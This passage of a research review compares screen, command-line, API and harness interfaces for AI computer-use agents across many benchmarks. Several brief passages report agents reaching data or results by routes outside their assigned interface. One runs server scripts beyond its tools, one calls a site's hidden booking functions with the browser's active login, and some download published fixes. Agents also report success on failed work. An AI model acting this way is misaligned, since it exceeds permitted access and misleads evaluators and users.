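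| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| CAD and 3D | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The screen worked better when the program's visible controls guided the agent through the job, as in audio editing. When the task was to add four chapter labels to a recording, every screen agent passed, while every command agent failed because the original commands couldn't reliably create the labels.

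Commands worked better than the screen when the result was a set of named objects with definite properties. This included some work that looks highly visual, such as a four-page diagram with labelled shapes and connecting lines. Agents using commands created each shape and line directly, while agents using the screen ran out of steps before finishing the diagram.

The falls in spreadsheets and documents after the repair were two and three tasks, so they may be due to chance. The web result is more informative because GPT-5.5 still failed 11 of the 17 web tasks when the commands could satisfy every checkpoint. Missing commands therefore can't explain those failures.

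### Did missing commands cause the failures?

Zhou and colleagues labelled the errors in 80 failed attempts by each of the two best agents. They attributed 93.8% of the command agent's failures to missing commands or to commands that didn't work as documented. The screen agent made a mistake in a sequence of steps, such as leaving out a confirmation, in 61.3% of its failures, and couldn't find or operate the right control in the other 38.7%.

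Some of the command failures would rarely happen to a person. In FreeCAD, a program for designing 3D parts, one task was to add a sphere and label it "Planet". When a user adds a sphere from the menu, the program gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the user changes only the visible label. The command agent had to choose the internal name itself. It chose "Planet" and failed, because the verifier checked for an object with the internal name "Sphere".

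The 93.8% figure almost certainly overstates how many failures a full set of commands would prevent. GPT-5.5 failed 228 tasks with the original commands. If missing or faulty commands were the only problem in 93.8% of them, fixing the commands should have turned about 214 failures into passes, but passes rose by only 93. In many of the other cases, the agent presumably chose the wrong command or made a further mistake.

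A comparison between models supports the same conclusion. With the same original commands, GPT-5.4 passed 24.3% of the tasks, about half as many as GPT-5.5. It passed none of the spreadsheet tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 47.2% of them. GPT-5.4 evidently had the commands it needed for those tasks but failed to use them properly.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the screen agent failed because it didn't know the programs. For 176 tasks, they added the menu paths and the order of the steps to the instructions. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2% (one extra task), and its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. The directions saved it some searching, but it still made mistakes carrying them out.

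### Many narrow tools or one broad one

Missing commands were an even larger problem in a test on business software. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, used 729 tasks in three systems: ServiceNow, which companies use for IT support and which employs the researchers; GitLab; and ERPNext, which handles business records such as orders and invoices. They gave the same models four different interfaces:

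| Interface | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made MCP tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

The last three interfaces produced almost the same success rates for each model, although the browser cost much more. The ready-made tools did far worse because they lacked many necessary functions. ServiceNow had 83 tools, but they made only 120 of its 330 tasks possible. When an agent had to order an iPad, it found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing the order, so it created a support ticket and failed. ERPNext had only seven tools, but they could read, create and update any kind of record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55.6% there, compared with 11.5% on ServiceNow.

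Leaving out the impossible tasks reduced the gap between Sonnet's scores with the tools and with the terminal from 40 points to 21. Much of the remaining gap came from tools that performed the right operation but lacked a necessary option. For example, a tool for reporting an incident might let the agent fill in a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens. Counting the operations the tools support would therefore overestimate their coverage.

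The general API tool, which could send any request to the system, closed the gap without giving the agent a terminal or any files. This is good evidence that the ready-made tools were limiting the models, since the models could do the work with fuller access to the same API.

The API couldn't replace the browser for everything. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. The terminal agent failed all ten tasks of this kind. It sent what looked like the right request and received a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies stored in the browser.

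The choice between browser and terminal mattered much more for weaker models. Gemma 4 31B scored 25.0% in the browser and 46.1% in the terminal, and Qwen 3.6 27B scored 34.8% and 54.5%. Both scored about 20 points lower in the browser, but the Claude models scored almost the same either way. A comparison in the browser would therefore show a much larger gap between strong and weak models than one in the terminal.

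### Giving an agent both

An agent that keeps the screen and gains commands should do at least as well as before, because it can ignore the new commands. *OSWorld-MCP* tested this with 2025 models by adding 158 tools to the OSWorld tasks. Human reviewers judged that the tools would make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient to complete.

With a limit of 50 steps, the tools raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 13.3% to 27.2% and OpenAI o3's from 12.8% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4, which already scored 40.1% with the screen, rose only to 43.3%. Its lead over Gemini shrank from 27 points to 16, so a good part of the original lead came from operating the screen better.

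The tools may cover OSWorld better than they would cover an ordinary day's work, even though the researchers removed any that served only a single task. The researchers had o3 write code to solve the OSWorld tasks, turned 72 working solutions into tools and combined these with tools from elsewhere.

More tools did not always help. The agents normally saw only the tools for the application in use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose from all 158 tools, its score with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, probably because the long list of descriptions made the model less likely to use a tool.

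The researchers also report a "tool invocation rate", the share of all tasks that an agent completed using a tool where one was useful and no tool where none was. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a rate of only 36.3%, mainly because it failed so many tasks. It completed 43.3% of all tasks, so it took the recommended route in about 84% of its successes.

Giving an agent a command line can hurt its performance more than giving it a set of tools. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave a command line to four agents that had been using only the screen, and their OSWorld scores fell by 2.5 to 11.5 points. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell further, from 38.8% to 18.4%. It also took fewer steps, but only because it failed sooner.

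Training reversed the effect. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of the small model to use only the screen and another to use both interfaces. The screen-only copy had a success rate of 50.4% and took 22.1 steps on average, while the copy trained on both had a success rate of 53.6% and took 14.0. The three-point difference in success could be chance, since each score comes from a single run, but the drop in steps is large. The loss before training therefore came mostly from the model's lack of skill with the command line, and the interface itself was useful.

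The trained agent used commands for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks and the screen for 74% of its steps in Chrome. It could also change its approach when one interface failed. In one task, it couldn't find a media player's maximum volume setting in the menus, so it raised the maximum in the program's configuration file.

Strong models can still choose badly between two interfaces. On ServiceNow, Bechard and colleagues found that the Sonnet agent solved 55 tasks in the terminal that it failed in the browser, and 51 the other way round. Always picking the right interface for the task would have given a score of 89.1%. With both available, Sonnet scored 72.1%, slightly worse than with either alone, while Opus scored 83.0%, better than with either. The 89.1% is probably too high a target, because two runs of the same agent through the same interface would also solve somewhat different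 tasks.

### Four ways to use an online shop

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four online shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest white Xbox or completing a purchase. One agent used the ordinary web pages (HTML) through their accessibility trees. The RAG agent, short for retrieval-augmented generation, searched an index of pages that the researchers had collected in advance. The MCP agent called each shop's own functions, and the NLWeb agent sent questions in plain English, which every shop answered in the same standard format. These are the averages over four models:

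| Interface | Tasks fully completed | F1 | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 57% | 0.67 | 241,000 | 291 s |
| RAG | 68% | 0.77 | 47,000 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 140,000 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,000 | 53 s |

F1 gives partial credit for finding some of the right products and subtracts credit for wrong ones. A perfect score is 1. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine the cost. Speed and cost improved much more than success did. The agents that didn't use web pages took about a fifth as long as those that did, mostly because they read less text and didn't have to move from page to page.

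Some of the modest gain in success may come from better search rather than from the interface. The other three agents had a search engine that matched products by meaning, while the web-page agent had to use the shops' own search boxes. Putting the better search engine behind those boxes would show how much of the difference came from search.

Agents also did better with web pages in some comparisons. When GPT-5 had to find products from a vague description, it fully completed 60% of the tasks with web pages, compared with 47% with MCP, 53% with NLWeb and 74% with RAG. On the 15 tasks that involved filling a cart or checking out, GPT-4.1 completed all 15 with web pages and 11 with MCP, while GPT-5 completed 10 with web pages and 14 with MCP. That is too few tasks to conclude much about other models, but the opposite results show that it is risky to rank interfaces using a single model.

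### Newer models and matched commands

The screen seems to be a smaller handicap for newer models. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026) compares successive versions of Gemini Flash on tasks from four competitions. The same software operations were available through a screen and through an API, so neither interface could lose points for a missing command. The screen and API scores were within four points of each other, and the screen scored higher in two of the four competitions. The paper also cites evidence that the gap has narrowed across generations of Claude.

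Even when two interfaces can do the same things, the way they present their commands can greatly affect an agent's score, at least for a small model. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares MCP tools with a command line that has the same capabilities. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the small model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with the tools and 56.7 with the command line. In WebShop, a simulated store, it did slightly better with the tools, scoring 64.4 against 59.5.

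Agents also don't always use the interface a researcher assigns. In one software task in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), only six of 21 runs with MCP tools attached relied on those tools alone. Unless someone has checked the records, a score labelled "MCP" may include work the agent did in other ways.

### When a missing command looks like poor reasoning

An API or command line helps most when the program stores the result as structured data, the task involves many similar steps, and the commands cover everything the task requires. It tends to hurt when a needed function exists only on the screen or when the model hasn't learned to use the commands. For strong models whose commands cover the task well, the main benefit now seems to be lower cost and less time, with little change in success rate.

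Coverage can be mistaken for reasoning because a benchmark score combines the two. If an agent fails every task that its commands can't complete, then:

Overall success = share of tasks that are possible × success on the possible tasks

The API agent in Song and colleagues' sample had commands for 50% of the tasks and succeeded on 66% of those, so its overall score is 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33. Suppose a second agent had commands for 90% of the tasks but succeeded on only 40% of those. It would score 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and rank higher, despite doing much worse on the tasks it had commands for. Even comparing the 66% and 40% success rates assumes that those tasks were equally hard for both agents.

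Which tasks are possible also depends partly on the agent. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent restricted to the ready-made tools used one to create a script, ran it on the system's server, and reached data that none of the tools exposed. A more resourceful agent can increase its own coverage, so some of the apparent difference in coverage is a difference in skill.

Incomplete commands make an agent look less capable than it is compared with people, who have nearly every function available on the screen. Publishing the share of tasks that the commands make possible next to each score would reveal this bias, and *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) proposes a similar measure for whole programs. Good commands can also make the agent look more capable than it is by replacing a long series of clicks with one step. None of these studies gave people the same commands.

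## How much does interface design matter when the agent stays the same?

The same agent can score very differently on two interfaces of the same kind, even when both offer the same functions. One interface might handle a common task with a single, clearly described call, while the other needs a dozen obscure ones. The difference can come from the application or from the harness that connects the model to it.

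### Four releases of the same program

The QGIS scores that illustrated the definition of friction come from DeskIF-Bench, a set of 255 tasks that Wu and colleagues built to study application design. It covers six desktop programs: the word processor Writer, the slide editor Impress, the drawing program Inkscape, the 3D programs Blender and FreeCAD, and QGIS. The researchers used four releases of each program, spaced roughly evenly in time, and changed nothing else. They kept only tasks whose results all four releases could produce. That check could use methods unavailable to the agent, so a few tasks may still need commands that some releases don't offer it.

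Both models scored higher on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs. The gains were largest in QGIS, where DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 41% to 69% and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 32 points. In Impress, the two models gained 19 and 18 points. Twelve gains out of twelve would rarely happen by chance, although the two models' results on the same program aren't independent.

The agents controlled each program through its software development kit (SDK), a set of functions for programmers, and never used the screen. The results therefore don't show whether newer menus are easier to see or click.

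In one QGIS task, the agent had to colour a map by each country's GDP, using bands of equal width. In the oldest release, 3.10, it had to work out eleven bands itself and assemble them through a long chain of poorly described functions. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 tokens of input. The newest release, 3.44, has a function that creates all the bands from a single width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

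Wu and colleagues explain such differences by three properties. Discoverability means an agent can find a function and learn how to use it from its description. Granularity means a function does roughly as much as the user wants done, as the new band function does. Observability means the agent can inspect what it has changed. QGIS is still weak on observability. For example, an agent can set the angle of a map's fill pattern with one function but has to search through the pattern's layers to read the angle back.

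It is less clear why the scores rose. On QGIS tasks that Haiku solved in every release, its solutions shrank from 30.4 operations to 21.2, but it spent just as many turns exploring. DeepSeek explored about 30% less and used slightly more operations. Both models gained about 30 points, so neither discoverability nor granularity can fully explain the gains. Familiarity may also matter, because training data probably includes more code for recent releases of Blender than for version 2.79, the oldest in the study.

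### Interfaces built for agents

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should redesign software for machines instead of adapting agents to software made for people. It treats today's special agent interfaces as a temporary step between the two.

Wu and colleagues built ANIS, a system that creates such an interface automatically. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 to explore a running program and write a command for each thing the program can do. ANIS keeps a command only if its effect survives saving and reopening the file, and adds a matching command for reading the result where it can. It also combines commands that agents often use together. In QGIS, for example, one combined command creates a printable page and adds the map, legend, scale bar and title.

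The researchers tested it on 368 tasks in eight programs:

| Interface | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI-Anything commands | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| The program's own SDK | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with combined commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

CLI-Anything did badly because it lacked most of the necessary commands. Compared with the SDK, ANIS used about three-quarters fewer tokens but raised the success rate by only six points. It also lowered performance on FreeCAD, where DeepSeek's score fell from 96.8% to 77.4%, partly because ANIS rejected operations it couldn't verify. The combined commands came from solved tasks in the same benchmark, which would inflate their results. On 110 tasks kept separate for testing, they raised the number of successes from 64 to 67.

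A better model made a larger difference than a better interface. With the ordinary SDK, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4%, 16 points more than Haiku, while ANIS raised Haiku's score by six points. Some of that six-point gain is arguably due to a stronger model too, since Claude Opus 4.8 had spent between 17 and 36 hours exploring each program in advance, and the interface made some of that work available in every task.

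The strongest evidence for observability comes from an experiment in which Wu and colleagues told DeepSeek not to use the reading commands. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. It fell by 30 points in the spreadsheet program and 20 in Writer, but did not fall in three other programs. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Without reading the chair's starting position, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees, received a message that the command had worked, and left the chair facing the wrong way. An agent needs to read the file before an edit as well as after it, so the 12-point drop reflects more than the loss of a final check.

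However, agents can miss errors even when they're able to inspect their work. Wu and colleagues found 581 attempts in which an agent reported success but the saved file failed verification. In 416 of them, the agent had read the result back and still missed the problem. Official documentation didn't reliably help either; it changed four models' scores by between −1.9 and +1.4 points.

### Screens redesigned for agents

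Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, tested agents that do use the screen. They built a small word processor with 63 functions and made several versions of it. The baseline followed the ten rules of thumb that the usability expert Jakob Nielsen wrote for human users. The revised versions had the same functions but made one or more of these changes:

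- larger buttons, with written labels that are visible without hovering the mouse;
- controls that stay in the same place and work in the same way, such as buttons for rotating a picture that users previously had to drag;
- explicit controls for moving forward, going back and recovering from a mistake;
- documented step-by-step procedures for common jobs.

Making the controls more visible raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL, a small model, from 0.13 to 0.31. All four changes together raised it to 0.59 and cut the average time per task from 129 seconds to 62. For an agent that used GPT-5.4-Mini for planning and a separate model for grounding, the success rate rose from 0.21 to 0.61.

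These gains would probably be much smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks that depended on the parts of the screen they had altered. The documented procedures also change more than the interface, because they give the agent part of the plan. That may be why they helped when Wu and colleagues' ordinary documentation did not.

With more visible controls, the GPT-5.4-Mini agent's grounding errors fell from 42% of attempts to 12%, but its reasoning errors rose from 25% to 37%. Most likely, the agent now found the right button and got far enough to make a different mistake, which no one could have predicted from the original error labels.

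The tests on people were much weaker. Four researchers with backgrounds in computer science and AI compared six screenshots from each version and mostly judged the two versions equal in looks, layout, flow and usability, but none of them carried out the tasks. Their judgements suggest that the revised screens look no worse to people, but don't show whether people work equally well with both. Visible labels might well help a newcomer, in which case the redesign would raise both human and agent scores, and the gap between them would change by less than the agent's gain.

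### Which human design rules fail to transfer?

Some design advice that works for people doesn't help agents. In *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, Gao (2026) turned seven established design principles into pairs of web interfaces and tested them with three models. Error messages that explained how to fix the problem helped the agents recover. Asking for confirmation and splitting a long form into several pages both added actions, with no demonstrated rise in completed tasks. Explaining why a button was greyed out made no consistent difference.

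Splitting a form into several pages spares people from dealing with everything at once. An agent can reread the whole form at every step, so it has less to gain from the split. Confirmation dialogs are harder to judge because Gao measured only their drawbacks. A dialog that slows down every deletion could still be worth keeping if it prevents one mistaken deletion.

How developers build a control can matter more to an agent than how it looks. Gao compared plain HTML with eight popular component libraries, using sixty common web components such as menus and date pickers. A mid-sized model completed 91% of the tasks in plain HTML and 68% to 87% with the libraries. Typical problems were choices that existed only after a click and controls whose current setting was hard to read from the page's code. Sixteen visual themes made almost no difference when the underlying structure stayed the same.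 That finding may not hold for agents that work from raw screenshots, since Gao's screenshots had the possible targets marked.

Gao turned the results into a design system called Affora and applied it to applications that other people had written. It helped when an application had a defect that Affora's rules covered. In one administration program, success on items hidden behind misleading labels rose from 23% to 64%, but success on items that were already visible fell from 93% to 90%. Two other applications hardly changed.

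Results from the simulated store WebShop are very good evidence that a single interface detail can cause a low score. The store's option buttons were hidden in a way that Affora's rules didn't cover, and agents fully completed 9 of 117 attempts both before and after the redesign. Gao then extended the rules to cover these buttons, and the agents completed 80. Because Gao made this repair after seeing the failure, the improvement is poor evidence for Affora's original rules.

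In another comparison, agents completed 46 of 60 attempts with the original interfaces. They completed all 60 with Affora, and did the same when Gao kept the original interfaces but gave them a file of written instructions. As with Norman's gulfs, changing either the interface or what the user knew was enough, so the 14 failures could count as bad design or as missing knowledge.

Gao tested only small and mid-sized models and no people.

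### The same model in a different harness

A developer who can't change an application can still change the harness, for example by adding batching, which lets the model issue several actions before it looks at the screen again. Batching accounts for the difference between Claude Opus 4.8's two results on *OSWORLD 2.0*, a gain of 5.5 points in partial score and two in strict score. Claude Opus 4.7's partial score barely changed, from 49.1% without batching to 48.9% with it, but its strict score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, a larger gain than Opus 4.8's. It is therefore unclear which model benefited more, and on 108 tasks a four-point change is only four or five tasks.

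Batching also gave the agents more chances to act, because the benchmark limits steps rather than actions. Opus 4.8 took 482 actions per task, up from 191 without batching, in about half as many steps.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of designing an interface specifically for a language model. It describes a harness for repairing software that replaced some ordinary commands with ones that suited the models of the time. For instance, its search command returned only the names of matching files, because showing the surrounding text overwhelmed the model. With GPT-4 Turbo, the harness solved 12.47% of the tasks in SWE-bench, compared with 3.8% for an earlier system that retrieved relevant files but couldn't interact with them. The difference reflects both the design of the commands and the ability to interact with files at all.

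The SWE-agent developers later built mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of agent code and offers only Bash, a standard command line. It has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The developers write that much of their earlier special interface is no longer needed because models have improved. SWE-bench uses this small harness for a separate leaderboard meant to compare models fairly. A shared harness removes one difference between the models, but the comparison is fair only if the harness suits them equally well.

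CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data, shows how badly that assumption can fail. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, describes what happened when the benchmark's team replaced its standard harness, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
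| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by nine points in one harness and lost to it by 36 in the other. That makes the interaction between model and harness about 44 points before rounding, which is larger than in the invented example of people and agents. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists only one run for each of these Claude Code results. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop between harnesses is four tasks and could be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks almost certainly isn't.

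Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped older models and hindered newer ones. Some of the remaining failures came from the grading. After the team corrected eight results by hand and removed an impossible task, Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%.

### Do better models need less help from design?

The history of SWE-agent suggests that they do, but the models, tasks and harnesses all changed between 2024 and the later results. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, made a more careful comparison. They measured how much a more elaborate harness adds to mini-SWE-agent when the model stays the same:

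| Tasks | Harness | Gain for a weaker model | Gain for a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 13.6 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.5 points (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | about 6 points (Qwen3-Max) | 2.7 points (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| ProgramBench | OpenCode | no consistent gain (older Qwen models) | 8.8 points (Qwen3.7-Max) |

On the two sets of repair tasks, the stronger model gained less. OpenHands multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds of success by about 1.8 and Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 1.3. The benefit therefore shrinks in log-odds as well as in percentage points, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference. However, the SWE-bench Verified figures come from a public leaderboard, not from runs that Hu and colleagues controlled.

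The ProgramBench results suggest the opposite. Its tasks require the agent to write a whole program from scratch, and only the strongest models consistently benefited from the extra tools. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on GitTaskBench, whose varied tasks use existing code.

How much design matters seems to depend on the kind of task as well as its difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only about a third of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, but still gained less than a point from OpenCode. Hu and colleagues point out that software repair follows a fairly fixed routine, and that developers may have trained recent models on it specifically.

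A more complex interface doesn't always help. On ProgramBench, better file-handling tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points, while automatically shortening the model's record of its earlier work lowered the score by 4.9 points.

Other tests found that strong models do about equally well in any competent harness. METR (2026), a research group, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's own very simple harness, then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness gave the longer time horizon. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if the two harnesses were equally good. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's harness, Codex, than in another of METR's own.

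The same model, Opus 4.5, gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when Claude Code replaced CORE-Agent. The tasks differ, but the simplest explanation for both results is that CORE-Agent was a poor match for the model and METR's harness was a good one. A stronger model may need less help from its harness but still perform worse with a poorly matched one.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated runs with the same model and harness, a control that most of these comparisons lack. In the typical comparison, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in each of the three harnesses.

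This doesn't quite show that strong models are special, because for most of the weaker models, none of the three harnesses was clearly best either. The exceptions depended on the particular pairing of model and harness. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. A likely cause is that OpenCode stopped when a response hit the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

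In some of these tests, design affected cost more consistently than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared harnesses with two recent models and found that success differed by at most 8 points, while token use differed 40-fold. In Liu and Han's study, the cost differences ranged from under 10% to a factor of four, depending on the model.

The evidence from screens more strongly supports the view that design still matters. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tested agents on desktop, web and mobile interfaces with added disturbances like those in real use. Every agent completed fewer tasks, and even the most successful one lost 16.6% of its original success rate. Agents that scored the same on clean screens could score very differently on noisy ones. In the comparison of browser and terminal for business software, however, only the weaker models did clearly worse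 in the browser.

There is also a theoretical reason a harness might continue to help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model can be able to perform every step of a harness's procedure but not the whole computation on its own. Without the harness, it might need to be larger or take more reasoning steps. This makes a lasting benefit possible but doesn't predict how large it will be on office tasks.

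Stronger models probably need less help with short, familiar tasks in reasonably good interfaces. The evidence doesn't support extending that to long or unfamiliar work, or to interfaces with real defects. Most of the evidence also concerns programming harnesses, so it is a weak guide to ordinary applications.

### What would a proper test need?

A proper test would give several models of clearly different strength the same tasks through both a good and a bad interface. The models should preferably come from one family, and the tasks should be hard enough to leave the strongest model room to improve.

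DeskIF-Bench is already close to this design, but its two main models are of similar strength, so it can't show whether better models cope better with old software. Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the newest release of QGIS, where it scored 77.8% and Haiku scored 64.8%. Running Opus on the oldest release too would complete the comparison. If its score fell by about 32 points, as Haiku's did, the stronger model would have coped no better with the older interface.

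The test would have to be large. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks, each run once in each harness, give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Comparing that difference between two models roughly doubles the sampling variance, so detecting a 5-point interaction would take nearly 900 tasks per model, or repeated runs. DeskIF-Bench has only 54 QGIS tasks, enough to detect a very large interaction but not a modest one.

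Experimenters would also need to put equal effort into fitting each interface to each model and give every agent the same web access. In Liu and Han's early runs, which they discarded, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A harness with a good web tool could have raised scores that way without helping the model repair anything.

None of these studies of application design measured how well people performed. People should do the same tasks on both versions of the software, using the screen or whichever interface they normally use. If the newest QGIS also raised people's success rate by 30 points, the agent's position relative to them would hardly change. If people did equally well with both releases, the comparison's result could depend on which release the benchmark's designers installed.

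## Are seeing, clicking and speed part of the interface or part of the skill?

Inaccurate clicking was the most common fault when researchers first tested agents on OSWorld. Leading agents now click well enough to score about 90% on it, and the quickest take roughly as long as a person. Agents still struggle with seeing and timing when the screen moves or the work depends on fine visual detail. Whether that counts as friction or as a lack of skill depends on what the test is meant to measure.

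### How much do missed clicks still matter?

Grounding means turning an intention such as "click Open" into a position on the screen. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts by early OSWorld agents and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often described the right step in their code comments but then clicked in the wrong place. Some of the attempts with inaccurate clicks would have failed anyway.

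An oracle test gives a better estimate of how many failures correct locations would have prevented. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) had a model describe each action in words while a person carried it out on a live website. The model completed 51.1% of the tasks this way, compared with 37.8% when the best automatic method had to find the right element. Correct locations therefore added about 13 points, but nearly half of the tasks still failed. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because a person following a vague description can correct it without noticing.

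By 2025 grounding errors were less common but could waste a lot of time and money. *OSWorld-Human* examined GTA1, an agent in which OpenAI's o3 chose each action and a smaller grounding model supplied the coordinates. In 23% of its failures, the agent kept repeating a correct plan with the wrong coordinates. One task was to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. o3 correctly chose the list of search engines in the settings, but the grounding model kept placing the clicks near the tabs at the top of the window. Loops like this wasted 72 of the agent's 100 steps, and one of them took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The test had only 39 tasks, so 23% of the failures is at most nine tasks.

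In Zhou and colleagues' 2026 comparison of screens and commands, GPT-5.4 couldn't find or operate the right control in 38.7% of its labelled failures. That share is larger than GTA1's, but the category is broader, and GPT-5.4 failed much less often than the agents of 2024. Its failures to find or operate a control work out to about 16 of every 100 tasks, while the early OSWorld agents clicked inaccurately in roughly 66 of every 100. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the improvement.

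Tests of grounding alone show a similar change. In ScreenSpot-Pro, released in January 2025, a model must point to a named control in a screenshot of professional software, such as a CAD program. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, or a square about 76 pixels wide on a 4K screen. The best model scored 18.9% when the test was released, and by December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 86.3%. GPT-5.2 could use Python, for example to crop and enlarge part of the screenshot, so some of the gain came from a better way of viewing the image.

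Some missed clicks are caused by the tools an agent works through rather than by the model. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test program that records the mouse and keyboard input it receives and compares this with the input the agent meant to send. The program exposed several errors in widely used tools for computer-use agents, which could make an agent fail even when it chose exactly the right spot.

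Adding a text description of the screen, called the accessibility tree, to the agent's screenshot doesn't reliably help either. *OSWorld-Human* tested this on one task from each of nine applications, with a limit of 50 steps. The tree reduced the number of steps in three tasks, including one in the image editor GIMP that fell from 49 to 17. It increased the number in five, and the agent reached the limit in all three office programs. The tree for an office program can contain thousands of elements, so the difficulty of reading it replaced the difficulty of seeing the screen.

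### A button that won't stay still

Most agents that work from screenshots take a picture of the screen, reason about it, send an action and repeat. They see nothing between screenshots. This rarely matters in a spreadsheet, which changes only when someone edits it, but it matters a great deal when something on the screen is moving.

In the moving-advertisement task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, a user wants the agent to select the Deluxe Suite at a Paris hotel on a booking site. The agent has to close an advertisement for $88 off before it can reach the hotel. In three successive screenshots, the advertisement is at the upper right, then the lower left, then the middle right. The agent locates the close button each time, but the button moves before the click arrives.

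GPT-6 Astra, one of the fastest agents that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, would be too slow to click a moving close button. It took about 90 seconds per task and acted in about six rounds, or roughly 15 seconds per round. If the button is 30 pixels wide and drifts at 50 pixels a second, it leaves its old position in under a second and could be 750 pixels away after 15 seconds. A person who had to close their eyes for 15 seconds before clicking would miss it too.

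The benchmark's designers argue that no amount of reasoning can make up for this delay. That seems too strong, because an agent could estimate the button's speed and aim ahead of it, or look for another way to dismiss the offer. GPT-5.5 got full marks on the task in a way the user probably didn't have in mind. It read the website's code, found the hidden functions behind the booking buttons and called them directly, using the login already active in the browser.

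An experimenter could test whether timing caused the failure by freezing the advertisement whenever the agent was thinking. If the agent then closed it and selected the room, the original failure was due to interface friction. Supplying the coordinates tests grounding in the same way. Freezing the screen wouldn't raise the benchmark's scores much, because only six of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen.

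### Easy for people and hard for agents

*OSWORLD 2.0* also uses the moving advertisement to explain why only 11.1% of the tasks that are easy for people (estimated at under 30 minutes) were easy for agents. A task counts as easy for agents if five models' average partial score was above 70%, and as hard if it was below 30%.

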